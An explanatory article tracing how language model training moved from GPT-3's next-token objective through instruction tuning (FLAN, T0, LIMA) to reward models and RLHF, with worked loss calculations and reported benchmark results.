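# From text prediction to instruction tuning and RLHF: how language models came to be judged on completing tasks

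## GPT-3 and the training objective of predicting the next token

A large language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. To produce a whole passage, software repeatedly picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the program again. Until about 2021, developers trained these models almost entirely on existing text, and this training did not check whether a model had carried out a request. Two later methods added such a check. Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks, each stated as an instruction with an answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to produce answers that score highly on a measure learned from human judgements. OpenAI used human-written answers and RLHF to build InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022, and this became the normal way to build a model.

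GPT-3 predates that change. The model Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That was ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. They trained it on 300 billion tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, each usually a word or part of a word. According to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, a typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, and until recently models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word in pieces and not letter by letter.

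Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A base model has had only pretraining. A prompt is the text a user gives the model to continue. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and unlike a prompt it changes the model's parameters. In 2020 it was the usual way to get a language model to do a particular task, and it required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. Brown and colleagues deliberately did not fine-tune GPT-3 because they wanted to know how much a model could do without it. A grader is whatever scores an output in training or testing, such as a person, a program's tests, an answer key or another model.

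In *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF, Lambert shows how a base model differs from a tuned one by giving both the same unfinished sentence, "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, answered that Bush was president in 2006, gave the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

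Engineers call both of these outputs "completions", but the word is ambiguous. It can mean any text that a model adds to a prompt, which is better called a continuation. It can also mean apparent completion, where the task looks done to the grader, whether or not it is, or actual completion, where the task the user meant is done. In a small example of the difference between apparent and actual completion, Brown and colleagues had GPT-3 correct the English of a sentence about renting a house. It fixed the grammar but also dropped the word "cheap", which changed the meaning. Someone who saw only the new sentence would probably have accepted it.

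The news article experiment in the same paper shows the gap on a larger scale. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 and several smaller models the titles and subtitles of 25 real news stories and had them write articles of about 200 words. People then tried to tell the models' articles from the human ones, and had difficulty with GPT-3's. But they were judging whether a person or a model wrote each article, so a fluent account of something that never happened could pass.

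### The loss, and two invented examples

Pretraining works by making one number smaller. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, that number is

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t from 1 to T.

The term p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 0 if that probability is 1, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.61 if it is 0.01. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to lower the average loss. This average is called the next-token objective, or next-token loss. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same formula on answers that developers have chosen.

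During pretraining, the model is scored on the probability it assigns to each next token in a document that somebody has already written. Its answers are never scored because it doesn't write any. It predicts each token from the real text that comes before it, rather than from its own earlier predictions.

Suppose the training data contain 100 texts with the words "The capital of Australia is", of which 70 continue with Canberra and 30 with Sydney. (Treat each name as one token, and suppose that nothing earlier in the texts tells them apart.) If the model gives Canberra the probability q and Sydney 1 − q, its average loss at that position is

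−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

The loss is lowest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7 and a loss of about 0.61. A model that gave Canberra, the correct answer, a probability of 0.99 would have a much higher loss, about 1.39, because its loss on each of the 30 mistaken texts would be 4.61. The loss rewards matching the frequency of statements, so it favors true statements only when they are the frequent ones. If 70 of the texts had continued with Sydney, the best prediction would have been Sydney at 0.7. This effect of frequency follows directly from the formula, but it is only part of the reason models state falsehoods.

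The earlier words in a text limit this effect, because they carry information about what comes next. An atlas and a careless holiday blog differ long before either mentions the capital of Australia, so a model can lower its loss by giving Canberra a probability near 1 in the atlas and a lower one in the blog. Developers also limit the effect by choosing the data. Brown and colleagues trained a classifier to favour web pages that resembled a collection they considered good, and they sampled their better sources more often. GPT-3's training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered web crawl. These choices shift the frequencies towards text the developers consider good, but they apply to documents before training starts, and nobody in this process judges an answer.

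The other example shows that the loss does not weight tokens by importance. In an answer of 200 tokens, a single token may decide whether the whole is right, such as a digit in a dose or the word "not" in a legal opinion. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.01, that token adds 4.61 to the total loss but only about 0.023 to the average over the answer. The model could offset this by raising the probability of each of the other 199 tokens by 2.3 per cent, say from 0.50 to 0.512.

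Training still takes such tokens into account. A token with a probability of 0.01 adds far more to the loss than one with a probability of 0.5, and it has a correspondingly larger effect on the parameters. But the loss gives no extra weight to tokens with serious consequences, so an unexpected adjective with a probability of 0.01 adds exactly as much as the dose does at the same probability.

The formula also has no term for finishing a task. GPT-3 could signal the end of a text with a special end-of-text token. It processed text in sequences of 2,048 tokens, and Brown and colleagues packed several shorter documents into one sequence, separated by this token so that the model could learn that they were unrelated. The token marks the end of a document, whether or not any task in it is complete. A forum page may end with an unanswered question, and a worksheet ends after its last exercise with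 none of the exercises done. When a base model gives the end-of-text token a high probability, it is predicting that similar documents tend to end at about that point. A base model may also keep writing after it has completed a task. In a list of questions and answers, the most likely text after a correct answer is another question, and the model will often write one.

### Getting a task out of a base model

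A base model only continues text, so the user has to supply a text whose natural continuation is the answer. Brown and colleagues compared three ways to do this. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt contains an instruction in ordinary language and no examples. In one-shot prompting, it also contains one worked example. In few-shot prompting, it contains as many examples as will fit, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case with the answer missing. None of the three methods changes the model's parameters.

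The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Brown and colleagues reported on three tests. In TriviaQA and WebQuestions, GPT-3 had to answer general-knowledge questions without looking anything up. In LAMBADA, it had to predict the last word of a passage.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
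| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

The most striking result is on WebQuestions, where the score nearly tripled when examples were added to the prompt. Those examples were other questions with other answers, so they can have provided little information about the test questions. Much of the poor zero-shot performance was therefore probably not due to a lack of knowledge. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of the expected answers, were unlike those in GPT-3's training data.

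LAMBADA shows the mechanism more clearly. The right answer is always the final word of a sentence, but a base model has no way to tell that from the passage, so it also gives probability to words that would carry the sentence further. Those are perfectly good continuations and wrong answers. Brown and colleagues recast the test as a series of sentences with a blank at the end and the missing word after an arrow, and with enough of these in the prompt GPT-3 produced single closing words. One example was not enough and did worse than none, perhaps, they say, because models need several examples to recognise the pattern. The smallest model in the family lost almost 20 points from the new format. (A good part of LAMBADA had leaked into the training data, but on the clean part GPT-3 scored within half a point of its overall result.)

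Brown and colleagues did not know whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the examples in a few-shot prompt or recognised one from its pretraining. They suspected that the answer varied from task to task. The ability to translate must come from pretraining, while unscrambling made-up anagrams looks more like learning from the prompt.

All three tests were graded against an answer key. On multiple-choice tests, Brown and colleagues computed the probability GPT-3 gave to each option and took the highest as its answer, so the model did not have to write anything. Such scores are decent evidence of what a model has learned, but weak evidence of what it will do when someone types in a request.

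### A frog in ancient Greece and a list called C

Two prompts in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) show what GPT-3 could do in that situation. The paper compares GPT-3 with InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on human-written answers and human rankings.

One prompt asks, in French, for a short story in French about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more requests for stories instead of writing one, and none of them mentioned a frog. They asked for stories about a child who wants to know everything about the games of the gods, a young man's adventure with a girl in a distant age, and a schoolchild whose imaginary friend lets him travel in time. InstructGPT began a story in which a lost and exhausted frog needs a means of transport, leaps into a time machine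 and is soon hurrying past the little inns of the ancient city.

The other prompt places the question "What is the purpose of the list C in the code below?" above a short Python function that computes a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose r things from n. The function fills a list with zeros, sets the first entry to 1, then passes over the list n times, adding to each entry the one before it, and returns the last entry. C therefore holds a row of Pascal's triangle, and each pass turns it into the next row. GPT-3 continued the question with four options, labelled A to D, for what C stores: the value of C[0], C[1], C[i] or C[i − 1]. It did not choose one. InstructGPT replied that the list stores values of the binomial coefficient as the function runs, and that the function uses it to calculate the result. Ouyang and colleagues call that answer not quite correct. It explains most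 of what the list is for but garbles how the function gets the result from it.

GPT-3's outputs are reasonable continuations. An instruction to write a story about a frog often appears in a teacher's list of similar instructions, and a question about the purpose of a variable often appears in a multiple-choice exam. Nobody has traced these two outputs to particular pages, so this explanation is inferred from their form. But it fits Ouyang and colleagues' general diagnosis that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

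The examples are limited as evidence because Ouyang and colleagues cherry-picked the prompts, though not the outputs, to illustrate the contrast, and did not measure these behaviours systematically. They also gave GPT-3 the prompts without the examples or framing that its users had learned to add. They report that GPT-3 gives an answer to the code question about half the time, so whether it answered depended on which continuation was sampled.

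### What the objective leaves out, and what it might bring in anyway

Brown and colleagues anticipated this problem in the limitations section of the GPT-3 paper. They wrote that the pretraining objective "weights every token equally" and does not distinguish more important predictions from less important ones. They added that users have to recast their task as a prediction problem, whereas useful systems such as virtual assistants might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions. They expected that scaling pure prediction would eventually reach its limits, and they listed possible remedies, including learning the objective from humans and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. OpenAI built InstructGPT along those lines within two years.

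A good reply to this is that people with goals wrote much of the text GPT-3 trained on, and many of them were good at what they did. Predicting the next line of a proof, or the next move in a negotiation, is easier with some grasp of the subject. janus (2022), a pseudonymous researcher then at the company Conjecture, states this view most fully in the essay *Simulators*. janus argues that if the loss on unseen text keeps falling, then in the limit the model must be learning every pattern that language records, including common-sense reasoning and the pursuit of goals. On this view, competence needs no separate reward because it is one of the things that make text predictable.

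GPT-3 gave this argument some support. Brown and colleagues found that as they used more computing power for training, the loss fell smoothly and scores rose on a broad range of tasks that the models had not been trained for. There were exceptions, such as deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, where GPT-3 did little better than chance. Janus would call such scores lower bounds, because a given prompt may not draw out the best a model can do.

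A model trained to imitate people can also outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on records of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in its data. They prove that low-temperature sampling can produce this effect. Lowering the temperature makes the model favour the most likely next token more strongly. At a temperature of 0.2, the probabilities of 0.7 for Canberra and 0.3 for Sydney become 0.986 and 0.014, so a model that has faithfully learned this mixture of right and wrong statements will almost always output the right one. In chess, different players blunder in different places, so favouring the most common move filters out many of the blunders. Where most people make the same mistake, low temperature makes the model more likely to repeat it, so if Sydney had been the majority answer, the model would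 almost always have given it.

The reply seems right about what a model can learn, but it is much weaker on what the model will then do for a particular user, and janus concedes most of this. The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" is that a model that predicts can simulate agents with any aims and any degree of skill, up to the limit of its own power, so predicting a fool accurately means writing foolish text. Janus says that the objective does not select for true answers, or for answers at all, and that a model given a question may just elaborate on it. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains the essay using an older typology of imagined AI systems, in which an agent pursues a goal on its own, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next, and an oracle answers questions. A person who types in a request usually wants a genie, but janus holds that GPT is none of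 these, although it can pass for any of them with the right prompt.

Code offers a way to measure how much this matters, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, fine-tuned GPT models on public Python code with the same next-token loss and called the result Codex. Some of its failures came from a lack of ability. When prompted to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of all four numbers, Codex wrote a tidy function that never changed w and multiplied only two of the numbers. If x, y, z and w are 10, 1, 2 and 6, the correct result is 96, but the function returns 12.

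The result of another of their experiments is harder to explain by inability. Codex wrote worse code when the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs than when it was clean. The gap remained when the prompt also included an instruction to write correct code. It grew with model size, although larger models wrote more correct code in absolute terms even after a buggy prompt. Chen and colleagues call this misalignment, a term they reserve for a system that can do what the user wants but doesn't. Their explanation is the one janus's thesis would predict. As *Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains it, buggy code in the training data probably tends to precede more buggy code, so a model that matches its data well should continue in the same way.

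Imitation of a bad programmer's style may not fully explain why models fail to complete buggy code. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four other code models on partial programs with potential bugs planted in them. On one set of problems, the models solved 41.1 to 54.9 per cent at the first attempt without the bugs, and 0.5 to 3.1 per cent with them. In many cases the models' most common continuations were the same with and without the bug, which suggests that the small change in the code did not affect their output. In other cases the output changed but still failed, perhaps because good code rarely contains examples of working around a bug.

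The Codex results do not show whether the model was imitating the buggy code in its prompt or had missed the bug. The failure of the instruction to write correct code fits either explanation, since the instruction would not help a model that had missed the bug. The gap between scores on clean and buggy prompts grew with model size, which slightly favours imitation because larger models should miss fewer bugs, but the gap could also have widened simply because scores on clean prompts rose faster. On either explanation, the model showed the skill after one prompt but not after a slightly different one, and the next-token loss did not train it to prefer the correct code the user wanted.

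### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

- May 2020: OpenAI researchers publish the GPT-3 paper, with its few-shot results and its criticism of the pretraining objective.
- Later in 2020: Another OpenAI team trains models to summarise text, using people's comparisons of summaries as the reward.
- July 2021: The Codex paper appears. Unit tests grade the model's programs.
- Later in 2021: The FLAN and T0 projects fine-tune language models on many existing datasets rewritten as instructions.
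- March 2022: Ouyang and colleagues publish the InstructGPT paper.
- 2 September 2022: Conjecture publishes janus's *Simulators*.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public.

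## FLAN and T0: learning to follow instructions from labelled datasets

GPT-3's users had to write each request as text that the answer would naturally continue. In the autumn of 2021, two research groups tried to remove that need by changing the text the model trained on. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma et al., 2021) described the earlier attempt, a Google model called FLAN. The researchers fine-tuned LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters, on 62 existing datasets that they had rewritten as instructions with answers, then tested it on kinds of task that the tuning had left out.

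### From a labelled example to an instruction

Researchers had built most of these datasets to train or test a model on a single task. In natural language inference, for example, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A row of such a dataset might hold the sentences "Maria sold her bicycle to a neighbour" and "Maria no longer owns a bicycle", with the label 1. Here 1 means that the first sentence leaves the second open, since Maria may have had two bicycles.

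A program turns this row into an instruction by copying the two sentences into a template, which is text with blanks to fill in. The result might be "Maria sold her bicycle to a neighbour. Can we conclude that Maria no longer owns a bicycle? Options: yes; no; it is impossible to say." The label becomes the answer "it is impossible to say".

Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset and picked one at random for each example. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so that film reviews labelled positive or negative also produced requests to write a review. The researchers listed the possible answers in the prompt because a base model may split its probability among "yes", "certainly" and "that follows", and a wrong answer with fewer synonyms can then get a higher probability than the right one.

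They mixed all the datasets together and trained for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, about 246 million tokens in total. This is roughly a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion tokens in LaMDA-PT's pretraining collection.

### The same loss on different text

For k pairs of instructions and answers, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, write the loss as

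−(1/k) × Σ log p(answerᵢ | instructionᵢ), summed over i from 1 to k.

The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the instruction and the answer's earlier tokens. The loss is therefore still the next-token loss, except that it averages over answers and leaves out predictions of the instruction's tokens. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes leaving these out as conventional.

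The change was in the data. Web pages often contain unanswered requests, but every text in the tuning set is a request followed by its answer. Hewitt and colleagues put the end-of-text token directly after the answer, so the model also learns to stop there.

As in pretraining, the model generates no text during training, so no grader sees its answers. One of Wei and colleagues' illustrations pairs "The dog runs." with "Le chien court." If each French word is one token, the loss after "Le chien" depends only on the probability the model gives to "court". Giving probability to "est", which could begin the acceptable translation "est en train de courir", therefore raises the loss exactly as much as giving the same probability to "dort" ("is sleeping").

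### Testing on unfamiliar kinds of task

A model tuned on one set of film reviews will probably do well on another, so its success there is weak evidence that it follows instructions. Wei and colleagues therefore sorted their datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and held out whole clusters. To test natural language inference, they tuned a model without inference or paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are similar. To test translation, they tuned another model without translation datasets. FLAN is a set of models, one for each cluster tested.

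When neither model was given worked examples in the prompt, FLAN did better than GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On 10 of them, FLAN without examples also beat GPT-3 with examples. This is an imperfect test of the tuning because GPT-3 was pretrained differently. Comparing FLAN with its own base model is a better test, and FLAN did better on most datasets.

Instruction tuning did not help on every task. FLAN beat the base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and of working out what a pronoun refers to. In these tests the model has to finish a sentence or passage, which a base model does anyway, and Wei and colleagues think the instruction was largely redundant.

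They also varied parts of the procedure to see which mattered. They held out three clusters and tuned on one of the remaining clusters, then two, and so on up to seven. Average scores on the held-out tasks rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven.

To test whether the instructions mattered, the FLAN researchers tuned one model on bare inputs and outputs and another on inputs labelled only with the task and dataset name. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on unseen tasks. The first model was at a disadvantage because it was tested with instructions but had seen none during tuning. The second, however, did worse than FLAN even when the test also used dataset names. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, give some reason for caution about how much of an instruction a model uses. They took prompts containing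 a task description and a worked example, and removed one or the other. According to Hewitt and colleagues, performance fell less than expected in both cases.

Instruction tuning substantially raised scores on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but lowered them for models with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks filled the smaller models' capacity, which made them worse at new tasks.

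### T0 and the wording of prompts

That explanation cannot be complete, because a 3-billion-parameter version of T0 improved. T0 came out of BigScience, a large research collaboration, a month after FLAN. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, built the main version from an 11-billion-parameter model of the T5 family, in which one half of the network processes the input and the other half produces the output. The model had first learned to fill in missing pieces of text, and then had some ordinary next-token training. They think this early training or their more varied prompts might explain the difference from FLAN, but they did not test either explanation.

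Thirty-six people at 24 institutions wrote the prompts in response to an open call. One prompt, for a dataset of paired questions from the website Quora, is written in the voice of a site administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts. Training on more prompts per dataset generally made results on held-out tasks better and more consistent.

Sanh and colleagues trained a single model, T0, and held out four types of task: natural language inference, pronoun reference, sentence completion, and deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. T0 had about a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters and matched or beat it on 9 of 11 datasets. Sentence completion was again a weak point. On one of the two datasets where T0 fell short, its median score rose from 33.65 to 57.93 per cent when the researchers removed the instructions.

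The two projects also chose the wording for their main comparisons differently. FLAN's 20 wins depend on using, for each dataset, the template that scored best on a separate set of labelled examples. Sanh and colleagues instead reported the median over all their prompts. Brown and colleagues had reported GPT-3's score for only one wording per dataset, so Sanh and colleagues tried ten wordings with GPT-3 on one inference test. The published wording scored 58.8 per cent (Brown and colleagues had reported 63.5), and the other nine had a median of about 53, close to what guessing would score. Sanh and colleagues therefore believed that GPT-3's published scores came from the best wording found by manual tuning. The gap between wordings deserves more weight than the count of datasets won, because people typing a new request have no labelled examples to show them which wording works.

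### What a stored answer can check

In both projects, the researchers measured success only in testing, by comparing the model's output with a reference answer stored in the dataset. For T0's held-out tasks, the model did not have to write anything, because Sanh and colleagues took the option it rated most probable as its answer, as Brown and colleagues had done with GPT-3.

Grading against reference answers gives the same response the same score every time, with no credit for a confident tone or a tidy layout. It suits tasks with one right answer, or a few that are easy to list, such as choosing a label or naming a capital city. It suits translation less well, because the usual scores measure overlap with a stored translation, and a good alternative may share few of its words.

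A stored answer is almost no use for judging a story about a frog in ancient Greece or a letter of complaint to a landlord, because a model could write any of countless good answers without matching it. FLAN's instructions were also short, typically a single sentence. Kung and Peng distinguish FLAN and T0, which aim at unseen tasks with clear boundaries, from models such as InstructGPT, which train on varied instructions and are given the kind that users write. OpenAI's labelers later preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of models tuned on the FLAN and T0 data.

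*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) points out that the FLAN and T0 tests mainly measure whether a model can do a new task, not whether it can set aside a familiar one when told to. A model that labels reviews correctly might keep labelling them when the user asks for something else. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) found a related weakness on multiple-choice tests. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy in nine of ten comparisons with base models, but it did not reliably make the models less sensitive to the style of the option labels.

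### How little tuning is enough

In 2022, Chung and colleagues at Google applied instruction tuning to a much larger collection of tasks in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*. Their tuned T5 models became known as Flan-T5. Zhou, Liu and colleagues used only 1,000 examples in *LIMA* (2023), where they count the earlier collection among the instruction datasets with millions of examples.

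LIMA is Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from online sources, mainly the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote the answers for another 200 and took 50 examples from an existing instruction dataset. The prompts were varied, but the answers kept to the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with other models' on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's as good or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 per cent of those with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

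Zhou and colleagues drew from this the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. They also found that as tuning went on, the model became worse at predicting 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange texts, normally a sign that training has gone on too long, yet ChatGPT graded its answers as more helpful. Even on a collection of good answers, a lower next-token loss did not mean better answers, so they stopped using the loss to decide when to end training and chose a version by hand with the help of 50 prompts.

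Hewitt and colleagues simplified the method further. The table shows how often a language model acting as judge preferred each altered model's answers to those of the same base model tuned on LIMA's full pairs. If the answers were equally good, the rate would be 50 per cent.

| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Tuning on LIMA's answers without their instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
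| Tuning on school mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Tuning on poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Tuning on short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Tuning on recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Tuning on chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Three hand-written rules, no tuning | 24.4 | not reported |

The model tuned on answers alone never saw which answer belonged to which instruction, so it must have learned to match them in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues tested this and found that the base Llama model gave an instruction's own answer a higher probability than another instruction's answer 80.4 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the tuned model did. The base model's problem was presumably that it gave even more probability to text that wasn't an answer, like the three extra story requests that GPT-3 produced.

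The three rules multiply the base model's probability for each possible next token by a factor and rescale the results to sum to 1. One rule makes the end-of-text token more likely as the answer gets longer, another changes the probabilities of 15 specific tokens, and the third penalises repetition. Removing the end-of-text rule reduced the win rate from 24.4 to 10.4 per cent, a bigger drop than removing either of the other rules caused. Ending answers at the right point may therefore account for much of the difference between a base model and one that seems to follow instructions.

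Llama-2's pretraining data may have included instructions with answers, which would make these results less surprising. But the results are similar for OLMo, whose developers did not deliberately include any.

However, a response in the right form can still be wrong. When asked how the American states got their names, the Llama model tuned on mathematics produced a fluent, orderly answer that incorrectly traced Georgia's name to "the King of Georgia" and Kentucky's to a Colonel James Kent.

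### Format, skill and the choice of grader

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with checkable answers. They tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples and found that accuracy kept rising, roughly as a power of the number of examples. On mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes continued to fall. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

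Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition that can be measured. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, the complexity is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on T, using θ, is at least δ }.

P is any program that may call the model, and its length includes any prompt, training examples or extra parameters it contains. If a very short program scores highly, most of what the task requires was already in the model. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the length of each program found is only an upper limit on it.

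Some of the programs were very small. One of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which none of the untuned models had scored above 29.6. The best scores on IFEval, which automatically checks whether answers follow instructions about such things as length, format and keywords, required programs of a little over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes). Pretraining was essential to these results. With the same methods, an Olmo3 7B model that had not been pretrained reached only 26.6 per cent on IFEval, compared with 68.5 for the pretrained one.

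These results fit with those of Raghavendra and colleagues. A few examples can get a pretrained model to a good score, but reaching its best score may take far more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that fully post-trained models needed only very short programs to reach their best scores. But that post-training included the practice data for both tests, which could explain part of the effect.

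Entity tracking, or keeping track of things as a story changes them, offers a more direct comparison. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) compares base and tuned versions of OLMo 2. Tuning raised scores by up to 52.4 points when the models had to answer explicit questions. It did not improve scores on an implicit measure of the same ability, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5 to 78.0 per cent. This supports Zhou and colleagues for at least one skill, since the tuned models were better at showing an ability they already had.

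How much data is enough also depends on how the model is graded. When Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT rate helpfulness, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples made no difference to the ratings. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that on IFEval, models trained on the full dataset consistently beat those trained on smaller, carefully selected ones, although selection helped on tests of knowledge and answer quality.

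Raghavendra and colleagues compared the two kinds of grader. They tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems, then tested both on GSM8K. Graded against the reference answers, the LIMA copy got 14.7 per cent right and the mathematics copy 46.5 per cent. When GPT-4o compared the two models' responses, using the prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4 per cent of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24 per cent. On the multi-step questions, GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model, by 57 per cent to 20. Raghavendra and colleagues explain the mathematics result by saying that a judge can favour a chatbot's style even when the answer is wrong.

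## Summaries judged by people, and how a reward model learns from them

Summaries, like stories and letters, are hard to grade against a stored answer. In 2019, two years before FLAN, researchers at OpenAI had people judge them instead. A language model wrote several summaries of a text, and a labeler (a person paid to write or judge answers) picked the best. Training then made the model more likely to write the kind of summary labelers picked.

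The method comes from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which Paul Christiano and colleagues trained programs in simulated environments using people's choices between segments of the programs' behaviour. As *B-Pref* (2021) explains, the researchers fitted a reward for each step by assuming that people tend to choose the segment with the higher total reward. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of these judgements took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage.

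Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor. A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used larger models and trained their labelers more carefully. Both teams worked with news articles and with Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary of their own. The procedure has four steps:

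1. One or more models write several summaries of the same post.
2. A labeler picks the best. Ziegler and colleagues showed four at a time, and Stiennon and colleagues showed two.
3. The researchers train a reward model to predict these choices. It is a copy of the language model that outputs a single score instead of probabilities for the next token.
4. The language model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more probable.

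The researchers can then collect comparisons of the new model's summaries and repeat the process.

In the fourth step, the reward model scores text that the language model itself has written, which never happens in pretraining or instruction tuning. A reward model does the scoring because people could not score that much text. Ziegler and colleagues collected at most 60,000 human judgements for each summarisation task, while training used two million summaries.

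The researchers asked labelers for comparisons because ratings had worked badly. When labelers rated texts from 1 to 10, good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model changed.

### From a choice to a score

Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for summary y of post x, and let p be the probability that a labeler prefers summary A to summary B. The method assumes that the difference in scores is the log odds of that preference:

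log [p / (1 − p)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference, written σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)). Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. The loss for one comparison is the negative log of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeler's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, other)).

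Suppose the preferred summary scores 1.2 and the other 0.2. The difference is 1, so the reward model gives the labeler's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the labeler had chosen the other summary, the probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The slope of the loss is also steeper in the second case (0.73 compared with 0.27), so the reward model's parameters change more when it predicts a choice wrongly.

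With four summaries, the probability of choosing one is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores. With two summaries, this reduces to the formula above.

This is the same kind of loss as in pretraining, with the labeler's choice in place of the next token, and it is also lowest when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. If 73 of 100 labelers prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A scores about 1 point more than B. If they split evenly, it is lowest when the scores are equal. The difference in scores therefore reflects how consistently people choose one summary over another, not how much better it is. A slightly tidier summary can gain a larger lead over its alternative than a summary that avoids a serious error, if everyone notices the tidiness and few notice the error.

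The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts averaged 0.

### The KL penalty

Both teams trained the language model to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the summary, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under a reference model, a fixed copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. Averaged over the summaries that the trained model writes, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The constant β scales the deduction.

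For example, suppose training has doubled the probability of every token in a 40-token summary. The log ratio is 40 × ln 2, or about 27.7. With β at 0.03, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit posts, the deduction is about 0.83.

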